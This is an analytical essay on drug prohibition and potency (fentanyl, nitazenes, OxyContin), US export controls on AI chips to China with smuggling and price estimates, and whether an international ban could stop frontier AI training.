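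The example also depends on a cost that rises with volume. If smugglers' costs depended on how much pure alcohol they carried, beer and spirits would become more expensive by the same amount per unit of alcohol, and drinkers would have no reason to switch. American drug penalties, which mostly depend on the weight and type of drug, encourage a switch to fentanyl. A ten-year minimum sentence normally applies at one kilogram of heroin or 400 grams of fentanyl. Since fentanyl is roughly 50 times as strong, a trafficker can carry about 20 times as many doses of it before facing the same minimum.

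### Fentanyl and nitazenes

Fentanyl is the best modern example of the iron law. Daniel Ciccarone of the University of California, San Francisco, estimated that all the illegal fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would fit into ten industrial barrels. Peter Reuter told Undark that few users were asking for fentanyl at first. Suppliers' costs therefore probably drove the switch to it more than buyers' tastes did.

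But the United States began restricting opiates in 1914, and fentanyl did not start replacing heroin on a large scale until about a century later. The ban alone can't explain that timing. Sarah Mars, a researcher who works with Ciccarone, points out that fentanyl is cheap to make and doesn't depend on poppy fields or the weather. These advantages would matter to a producer even if smuggling were free. Most European countries ban heroin too, and fentanyl has not replaced it there. *‘Narconomics,’ not prohibition, is behind the rise in synthetic drugs*, an opinion piece from October 2025, concludes that economics is a more powerful force than the iron law. The two explanations overlap, since smuggling is one of a trafficker's costs.

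Caulkins calls the iron law "bogus". Much of the fentanyl that enters the United States comes as pills that weigh about 120 milligrams and contain only about 2 milligrams of the drug. He argues that if bulk were a serious problem, Mexican traffickers would smuggle pure fentanyl and press the pills after crossing the border. This is good evidence that traffickers don't always minimise volume. However, the pills are already so small that shrinking the cargo further may not be worth running pill presses near American police.

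Recent changes in strength don't follow enforcement closely either. Fentanyl became weaker during the shortage that began in 2023. Judging by urine tests, it has since become much stronger in the West and stayed weaker elsewhere, although federal law is the same nationwide. Stricter enforcement can evidently encourage a switch to a stronger drug, but also weaken that drug on the street by making it scarce.

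Supporters of the iron law expect nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids, to follow fentanyl. The Cato Institute's *Prohibition's Chemistry Problem* describes a steady progression from prescription pills to heroin, then to fentanyl and now to stronger drugs. The Swiss company Ciba developed nitazenes in the 1950s but never sold them as medicines, and they began to appear in toxicology reports in early 2019. According to Cato's testimony to Congress, they are roughly 20 times as strong as fentanyl, although strength varies widely within the family.

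Saving space is a poor explanation for a switch from fentanyl to nitazenes. Suppose smuggling any drug costs $10,000 a kilogram, or one cent a milligram, and a dose of heroin is 10 milligrams.

| Drug | Size of an equivalent dose | Smuggling cost per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 10 mg | 10 cents |
| Fentanyl (50 times as strong) | 0.2 mg | 0.2 cents |
| Nitazene (20 times as strong as fentanyl) | 0.01 mg | 0.01 cents |

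Replacing heroin with fentanyl saves dealers almost ten cents a dose, but replacing fentanyl with a nitazene saves only a further fifth of a cent, so dealers more likely turn to nitazenes because the ingredients are easier to get or the law does not yet cover a particular compound. Nitazenes had begun to appear before China's ban on fentanyl-type drugs as a class took effect in May 2019, but China had promised the ban the previous December, and producers may have prepared for it. If this explanation is right, bans push dealers towards unfamiliar drugs, which may or may not be stronger.

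Veterinary sedatives fit that pattern. In 2023 Edward Sisco, a chemist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warned that if lawmakers banned xylazine, an animal sedative mixed into fentanyl, suppliers might switch to another one. Pennsylvania restricted xylazine that year. By the end of 2024, a more potent sedative called medetomidine had largely replaced it in Philadelphia.

### OxyContin and heroin

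The best evidence that restricting one drug can push people to a more dangerous one comes from a change to OxyContin, a prescription painkiller. People who misused it often crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer replaced them with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. The DEA had warned that some users might turn to heroin, and heroin deaths rose by 45 percent between 2010 and 2011.

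Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the pill was reformulated. In states where misuse had been more common, it fell further and heroin deaths rose more. If heroin had become cheaper or more popular everywhere, the increase in deaths should not have depended on earlier OxyContin misuse. Alpert and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the national rise in heroin deaths to the reformulation.

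Evans, Lieber and Power also used the timing of the reformulation in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019). Heroin deaths began to climb the month after the new pills arrived, and they rose most where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easy to get. Evans and colleagues found no fall in combined deaths from the two kinds of drug, because one person died from heroin for each painkiller death that the change prevented.

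Both studies cover only the first few years. The new pill may have stopped some people from becoming addicted, a benefit that would take longer to appear. But it probably also enlarged the heroin market that fentanyl later took over. Neither effect depends on police pressure or shipment size, so the case is weak support for the iron law as Cowan stated it. Unlike a pharmacy pill, a bag of heroin has no known dose, which may matter more for a regular user than which drug is stronger.

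### Legal cannabis and tobacco

Keith Humphreys of Stanford University points out that cannabis has become stronger in American states where it is legal, and that tobacco companies add nicotine to cigarettes to make more money. Heavy users account for most sales of many addictive products, so legal firms have their own reasons to sell strong ones.

Beletsky has called the iron law a useful rule of thumb, "not an ironclad law". That weaker claim is reasonable for alcohol, because beer regained much of its market after repeal. For drugs in general, a ban seems to be one of several things that favour strong products, along with new chemistry and the tastes of heavy users. Governments can tax or limit the strength of a legal product, as many do with alcohol, but they can't regulate the strength of what illegal sellers offer.

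### Labels, testing and reputation

A strong drug is much less dangerous when users know how strong it is. Whiskey is eight times as strong as beer, but drinkers can read the label and pour a smaller glass. Someone used to powder that is 10 percent fentanyl will take twice the intended dose if the next bag is 20 percent. Jennifer Carroll, a medical anthropologist, told Undark that people die more because they can't dose properly than because of potency itself.

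Customers in a legal market can believe that label because inspectors can test the product at a known factory, customers can sue if it harms them, and a company with a brand to protect can lose years of future sales over one bad batch. A bootlegger who removed every trace of methanol had no way to prove it to strangers, so they had little reason to pay more for his liquor.

Illegal sellers do have some reason to be careful, because they lose future sales when a customer dies. Drug users tend to stay with a dealer they trust, and arrests can break that relationship. A study of Marion County, Indiana, described in Undark, found that fatal overdoses rose nearby in the three weeks after police seized opioids. The researchers suggest that users had to buy from people they didn't know, who sold drugs of unfamiliar strength. Police may also make more seizures where a dangerous batch is already circulating,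 so the seizures may not have caused all of the extra deaths.

A legal market does not make a dangerous product safe. Cigarettes and the original OxyContin came from companies with brands, laboratories and lawyers, and both killed a great many people. A legal market protects buyers best against harm that they notice quickly and can trace to a seller, so it prevents methanol poisoning from gin far more reliably than lung cancer from cigarettes.

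Health agencies can supply some of the missing information while a drug is still illegal. Since 2021, Sisco's laboratory has tested swabs of used syringes and empty bags from needle exchanges and quickly reported what they contained. In 496 samples from 2021 and 2022, it found 174 combinations of substances. But the tests only identify what someone has already used, and the dealer may sell a different mixture the following week.

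## What has the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China shown?

Since October 2022 the United States has banned companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. This is the closest existing example of a ban on something AI developers need, and it has created a black market. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, usually at no more than double the American price. During 2026 the black-market price of Nvidia's best server rose to about five times the American price, partly because enforcement got tougher and partly because demand in China grew quickly. There is little direct evidence of how much the ban has slowed Chinese AI.

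### What the rules forbid

The US Commerce Department first restricted all chips above certain technical limits, then tightened those limits in October 2023 to cover more chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, developed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell in China. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 too, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. The department lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

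Similarly, the Trump administration approved exports of the H200, a stronger chip, but Chinese customs officers were told to block them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation from June 2026. The Chinese government is therefore causing part of the shortage in China, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

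Until recently, it was also generally legal for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and the rule took effect three days later. Nvidia had already begun to limit these rentals by telling its overseas cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their customers had to be non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

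### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and be sold in China.

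The first route starts from court cases and press investigations. Epoch AI listed every alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The central assumption is that investigators detect about 25 percent of the trade. Dividing 282,000 by 25 percent would give 1.1 million, but after the reductions the median estimate is 530,000.

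The 25 percent figure is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based it on research into tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 percent. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives the upper limit as 60) and says it can't tell from the evidence which end is nearer the truth. Two cases also make up almost 90 percent of the list. One involves servers from the American company Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, about 50,000 more than Nvidia later counted at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

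Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the number of banned chips each might sell. Reporters have found dozens of dealers who offer such chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which raises the total in this example to about 146,000. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

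The two results agree well, but they are not fully independent because they share several deals. Epoch AI's combined interval is narrower than either route's interval, which would be justified only if the two routes' errors were unrelated. It also calls it "almost certain" that the true figure is above 300,000. That is too strong, because its first route leaves a 5 percent chance that the figure is below 180,000.

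Trade records also point to possible diversion through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the manufacturer's prices in the Supermicro case. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, but this gap is very large. Some of these servers may already be in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

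Documents that name particular chips reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks the true volume is much higher, since it counted only chips named in the records.

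Nvidia has described smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair when smuggled chips are compared with the world's compute, of which they make up 3 percent, but not when they are compared with China's, of which they make up a third.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the scheme began around October 2023 and that the defendants concealed it from Supermicro's inspectors and the government. The prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which has since cut ties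 with all three.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026), but no better source confirms the new date.

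Sun's plea makes it much more likely that a large scheme existed, but it does not prove how large it was or what Liaw knew. Prosecutors say that $510 million of servers reached China, all in April and May 2025. They also say that most of the total $2.5 billion of servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did.

### How far have prices risen?

A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, among its most advanced, cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and 7 million in April 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. By June the price was above 8 million. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), found that sellers in Shenzhen were asking over 15 million yuan in September and over 17 million on October 10. Downing reported a price of $2.8 million in early November. The newest figure, $3 million, comes from *美封殺AI算力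 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on the South China Morning Post.

| 2025–26 | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $570,000 | 1.1 |
| April | 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | 1.8 |
| June | over 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | 2.0 |
| September | over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 4.1 |
| October | over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 4.6 |
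| Early November | | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| Early December | | $3.0 million | 5.5 |

The last column uses Reuters' American prices of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 from April. According to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, the Financial Times put the American price at about $400,000, which would make the Chinese price in June 2.75 times the American one.

Most of these are asking prices, and many of the offers may have no servers behind them. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for a B300 server in Shenzhen and never completed a sale. One evening he and 40 or 50 other people waited outside a hotel where the owner of some servers was supposedly staying. Everyone he asked was also a broker. When dozens of middlemen pass on the same offer, the market can look larger than it is.

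A regulatory filing supports the other evidence of high prices. Moonshot AI, one of China's leading AI companies, agreed in August to rent 32 B300 servers, which the filing values at about 4.5 times the American price, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 鉅亨網's *#B300 新聞*. That is close to what sellers in Shenzhen were asking in September and October.

The premium used to be much smaller. In two of the earlier deals on Epoch AI's list, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million and chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million. In 2024, Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour to rent a server with eight A100 chips, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Cheaper electricity or idle data centres may explain part of the difference, but the chips were evidently not scarce.

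### Was it enforcement or demand?

The timing suggests that enforcement helped push up prices. Four people in the industry told Reuters that prices rose sharply after the March prosecution put pressure on smugglers. Taiwan and Malaysia also opened investigations, and in August prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over illegal exports of advanced servers. Servers with A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, tripled in price between late 2025 and June, suggesting that buyers could not easily get newer chips.

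But demand was also growing. Chinese AI companies process text in small units called tokens, and several reported using six or seven times as many in February and March 2026 as in December, which takes a lot more compute. Memory chips also became more expensive worldwide, which helps explain why the American price of a B300 server rose by 10 percent between late 2025 and April. The Chinese price rose by 75 percent over the same months. Worldwide costs can therefore explain only a small part of the Chinese increase, but comparing the two countries does not show how much of the rest came from enforcement and how much from demand within China.

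To separate the effects of supply and demand, researchers would need to know how many chips smugglers brought in during 2026. The price in yuan rose to 4.25 times its earlier level between late 2025 and October. With a constant price elasticity of demand of -0.5, this would happen if supply fell by half and demand stayed the same, or if demand doubled and supply hardly changed. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, so it cannot show which is closer to the truth.

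The November rule on foreign data centres gives a cleaner test. In about two weeks after the announcement, the price of renting a B300 in China rose nearly 10 percent. In the United States, the hourly price fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November. Rising demand for AI would normally push both prices up. Data centres elsewhere in Asia also began to look for American customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The rule probably made compute scarcer in China and more plentiful elsewhere, but a few weeks of prices is not much evidence, and American rents may have started to fall before the rule.

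Enforcement therefore seems to have raised chip prices more clearly than it ever raised cocaine prices. Lost chip suppliers are hard to replace because few people can order hundreds of Nvidia servers without attracting attention. Suppliers were also hard to replace in the longer-lasting drug shortages.

### Who earns the difference?

A B300 server costs $3 million in China, about $2.45 million more than in the United States. In Reuter and Kleiman's model of drug dealing, competition would reduce such a markup until it only covered sellers' costs and risks. But newcomers can enter the chip trade only if they can get chips, so sellers who have them can charge whatever the most eager buyers will pay. Much of the $2.45 million is probably profit from scarcity rather than compensation for risk.

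Caijing's interviews support this. The companies outside China that obtain the servers make most of the money, while most brokers inside the country earn little or nothing. The broker in Shenzhen hoped for a fee of about 33,500 yuan per server, which is 0.2 percent of the October price. A man who arranged transport for two servers from Japan thought they were worth 60,000 or 70,000 yuan each. He later learned that the two together would have sold for more than 10 million yuan.

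Fraud and broken contracts are common. A broker gave Caijing the example of a seller who agrees to deliver a server later for 7 million yuan, but by the time it arrives, the price for immediate delivery has passed 13 million. The seller can pay a penalty of 30 percent of the contract price, or 2.1 million, sell the server to someone else and still make 3.9 million more than by honoring the contract. Courts are unlikely to help the buyer because the goods entered the country illegally. The risk of default may explain why, in September, servers cost over 15 million yuan for immediate delivery but 10.3 million under a contract for delivery within four to eight weeks. Drug dealers can't rely on courts to enforce their contracts either, but Caijing's brokers complain of swindlers and unpaid fees, not violence.

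### What do Chinese companies use instead?

The simplest substitute is an older or weaker Nvidia chip. Sellers in Shenzhen who have run out of B300s now offer the H200, H100 and A100. Buyers have also modified gaming cards to run AI models. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a card for professional workstations, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000 by June.

Weaker chips can be a very expensive way to buy compute. Before the 2025 restriction, Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion of H20s, which Epoch AI counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly $82,000 for each H100-equivalent, compared with about $18,000 at the manufacturer's price for the servers in the Supermicro case. Even at twice that price, the smuggled servers would have cost less than half as much for the same compute. This comparison understates the H20's value a little, because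 the chip has plenty of fast memory and runs finished models better than its processing speed implies. Even so, the price gap gives companies with a legal alternative a reason to turn to smugglers.

The legal trade can also be larger than the smuggling. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026). At about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China through 2025 would have cost about $12 billion, a third of the value of this $35 billion order. Nvidia has said it can't guarantee that it will fill the order.

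Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, can't yet replace Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, went on sale in March, but output is limited and its software is well behind Nvidia's. Reuters reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have nevertheless begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. This shift may be the ban's most lasting effect, because buying from Huawei instead of smugglers helps to build an industry that will be harder to restrict with American export controls.

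Renting chips abroad was probably the most convenient substitute, because it required no smuggling. Epoch AI's estimates leave out these rentals, so they understate how much advanced compute Chinese companies could use. The November rule has disrupted this trade. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers soon offered thousands of B300s they had meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. It is too early to know how many Chinese companies will get licences or find providers willing to ignore the rule.

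### Has the ban slowed Chinese AI?

The ban has clearly limited how much compute China has. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest for AI, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones without the ban, so it did not cause the whole gap. But Chinese companies that pay several times the American price for a server would presumably buy many more at the normal price.

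Less compute does not necessarily mean slower progress, and there is little evidence on whether the ban has slowed Chinese AI. Chinese models' share of the world's token use reached 32 percent in March 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by The Standard. The Standard puts the share a year earlier at 5 percent but also says it nearly tripled, so one of those figures must be wrong. Either way, the ban did not stop Chinese companies from winning users. But popularity is a poor measure of how advanced a model is, because people may choose a weaker model for its low price. Growing use may even slow the development of new models, because a company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between serving customers and training.

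Chinese developers have also kept some access to the best hardware. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that the published weights of six Chinese models contained traces matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. The models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and a company in the Ant Group. The traces do not show where the chips were, and the developers could have legally rented them abroad at the time. Access to some B300s also does not mean a company has enough of them. Moonshot's 32 servers contain only 256 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

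A convincing estimate of the delay would compare Chinese AI with what it would have been without the ban. That is very hard, because no one can observe China without the ban and the rules have changed almost every year. Companies that lost access to chips also had more reason to find methods that need less compute, so the ban may have slowed some work while encouraging other work that made up for part of the delay.

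### Why the chip ban is an unusual case

Enforcement largely stops at the Chinese border. Chinese law does not forbid companies from reselling chips that the United States has restricted, and dealers have advertised them openly online. Caijing warns that brokers can still face charges if they help smuggle goods past Chinese customs. But no Chinese police force is trying to keep Nvidia chips from Chinese companies the way American police try to keep cocaine from users. The United States has to stop the chips before they reach China or persuade other governments to do so.

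The buyers are also very different from drug users. They include some of the world's largest companies, which can pay $3 million for a server but have a lot to lose from US sanctions. Many therefore rent Nvidia hardware from smaller firms instead of owning it. Large buyers also want repairs and technical support, which Nvidia refuses to provide for smuggled servers. A threat that would not deter someone addicted to heroin may deter a company with shareholders and foreign customers. It does not deter every company, since investigators found B300s in the network of the state-owned China Telecom.

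The rules restrict where chips go and who uses them, not whether anyone builds advanced AI. Nvidia can still sell American companies the servers it cannot sell to Chinese ones. The day after the Commerce Department announced the November rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said she expected the company's results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply. Other customers will probably train and run AI models on the B300s that Chinese customers can no longer rent.

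## Would a ban on frontier AI raise its cost enough to stop it?

A ban would probably stop companies from openly training frontier AI. Few of them can afford it, they depend on the same handful of suppliers, and very large data centres are hard to hide. A government working in secret would be much harder to stop, because it could pay even a much higher price. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a ban that only made compute more expensive would delay superintelligence without preventing it.

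### What does frontier AI cost to build?

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates from Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the leading run in 2023. That figure covers only the share of the chips' working life used by the run. A developer who could no longer rent compute legally would have to buy the chips outright. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) estimates that a frontier model needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At $34,000 each, the release price of Nvidia's H100, they would cost between $340 million and $3.4 billion, excluding the building and electricity.

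The final training run is also a small part of the compute spending behind a frontier model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final training made up about 12 percent of this spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Someone who already knows which experiments worked can skip most of them, so copying a frontier model after a ban should cost far less than developing the original did. Building a more advanced model would still require new experiments, and the leading companies would no longer be running them.

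Compute is usually the largest cost. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. If a ban doubled the price of hardware and changed nothing else, total costs would rise by about half to two thirds.

### How does the industry compare with bootlegging and drug dealing?

Alcohol and drug bans raised prices mostly by making the work of many small sellers riskier and less efficient. A ban on frontier training would apply to a very different industry.

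| | Alcohol under Prohibition | Illegal drugs | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers and sellers | Very many, including households | Very many dealers, fewer large importers | Five large American companies and a few Chinese ones |
| Cheapest way to start | A pot, sugar and a fire | A batch of drugs to resell | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Fixed equipment | A small still | Very little | 10,000 to 100,000 linked chips |
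| Visibility | Could fit in an apartment | Small packages, mostly private sales | Largest sites visible from space |
| Suppliers of key inputs | Any farm or grocer | Many farmers and chemical firms | One main chip manufacturer |
| Legal stocks to divert | Industrial alcohol | Medicines and industrial chemicals | About 20 million AI chips |

The most important difference between frontier AI and alcohol or drugs is how easily newcomers can replace producers who leave. When the legal breweries and distilleries closed, anyone with a still could take over some of their customers, and a new drug dealer needs little skill or capital. Very few organisations could replace the five companies covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI used an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory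 1.0 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. These companies have investors and famous executives, so the threat of prosecution should deter them more than it deterred bootleggers.

Chip-making is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. To print the tiny circuits, TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply most of the special fast memory. TSMC also controls almost all the capacity for packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

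Drug shortages lasted longest when few others could replace the lost suppliers, so a chip shortage could last a very long time. Barnett notes that new chipmaking methods have historically taken decades to mature. The main gap in a ban without China's cooperation would be Huawei, which made about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025 through a separate manufacturing chain.

Being able to see data centres would help enforce a ban less than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) covers 75 large sites, with satellite images and estimates of their power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using such images to help verify international agreements. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 American data centres in its database of large sites at launch held only about 15 percent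 of the world's AI compute.

Smaller sites are much easier to disguise. A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts before cooling. That is roughly as much as 8,000 American homes use, but a large factory can use that much too. Inspectors could easily spot a site with a million chips from the air, but they would probably need sales records or informants to find the smallest cluster that could train a frontier model.

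### How would supporters enforce a ban?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that makes use of this concentration. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Barnett does. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as additions) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers have already exceeded the 10^24 limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

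Governments would also find existing chips and move them to monitored data centres. Nobody would be allowed to keep a group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, anywhere else. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. Anyone who wanted to break the limit quickly would have to collect many more chips, and inspectors would look for these larger groups.

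In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues call their version of the plan a "Pause Button". They would control chips when factories make them, when companies sell them and when customers use them. Chips might, for example, need a licence that expires, or be unable to work in groups above a certain size. They acknowledge that some of this technology is not ready.

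The arms treaties that serve as precedents have mixed records. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have joined, controls precursors as well as weapons, and governments have destroyed nearly all the stockpiles they declared. Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discovered undeclared enrichment plants in Iran, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and later built nuclear weapons.

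Supporters also expect most people to obey. *Why a research ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that making it illegal to publish better AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations. It gives no evidence for that figure. The claim is plausible for large companies, which would find it hard to pay thousands of staff and rent data centres in secret. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. If the ban deterred 99.9 percent of 20,000 such people, only 20 would remain, and the police could investigate each of them.

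### Would a higher price stop governments?

A government could probably afford to train frontier AI even if a ban made it much more expensive. If a ban raised the cost of a $500 million training run tenfold, the run would cost $5 billion, while the United States spends more than $800 billion a year on its military. Even a private company, Anthropic, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. To stop governments, a ban would have to rely on detection and the threat of retaliation.

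*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, argues that no government would build superintelligence if it understood that doing so would kill everyone, including its own leaders. Other countries could use military force against a government that went ahead, much as the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But the page concedes that a reckless government might proceed if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Many officials could be that optimistic, or more so. The argument therefore works only if supporters persuade most powerful governments that the danger is extreme.

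A ban in only one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

### What about the chips that already exist?

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them by the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips inspectors miss, even if those are a small share of the total. If inspectors found 99 percent of the 20 million, the other 200,000 would still be enough for Barnett's largest training run, provided that one group could gather them. By the end of 2025, smugglers had already brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. Inspectors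 would also have to look well beyond the five leading developers, which together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Barnett expects that some governments would stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming, or refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

AI chips currently become uncompetitive quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the typical leading chip is no longer used for new frontier models about four years after its release, and the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. Under a ban, old chips would stay competitive for longer, since nobody could legally use newer ones for a larger training run. A hidden cluster from 2026 might remain competitive until it broke down.

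Even chips that inspectors had found would pose a risk. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models in monitored data centres, so a government that left the treaty could seize those chips and start training quickly. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving other countries time to respond. But everyone would lose the benefits of current AI, and Scher and colleagues accept less time to respond in order to keep them.

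### Illustration 1: how long does a higher price delay a developer?

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget that is just enough to reach some level of ability today. A ban then doubles the price of compute, so the budget buys only half of what the developer needs. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for that level of ability threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After t years, the developer needs only 1/3^t as much compute as before. The budget is enough again when 3^t = 2:

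t = log 2 / log 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

If the ban makes compute ten times as expensive, the developer has to wait about 2.1 years (the solution to 3^t = 10). The delay happens only once, so the ban would have to triple the price of compute every year to keep that level of ability permanently unaffordable.

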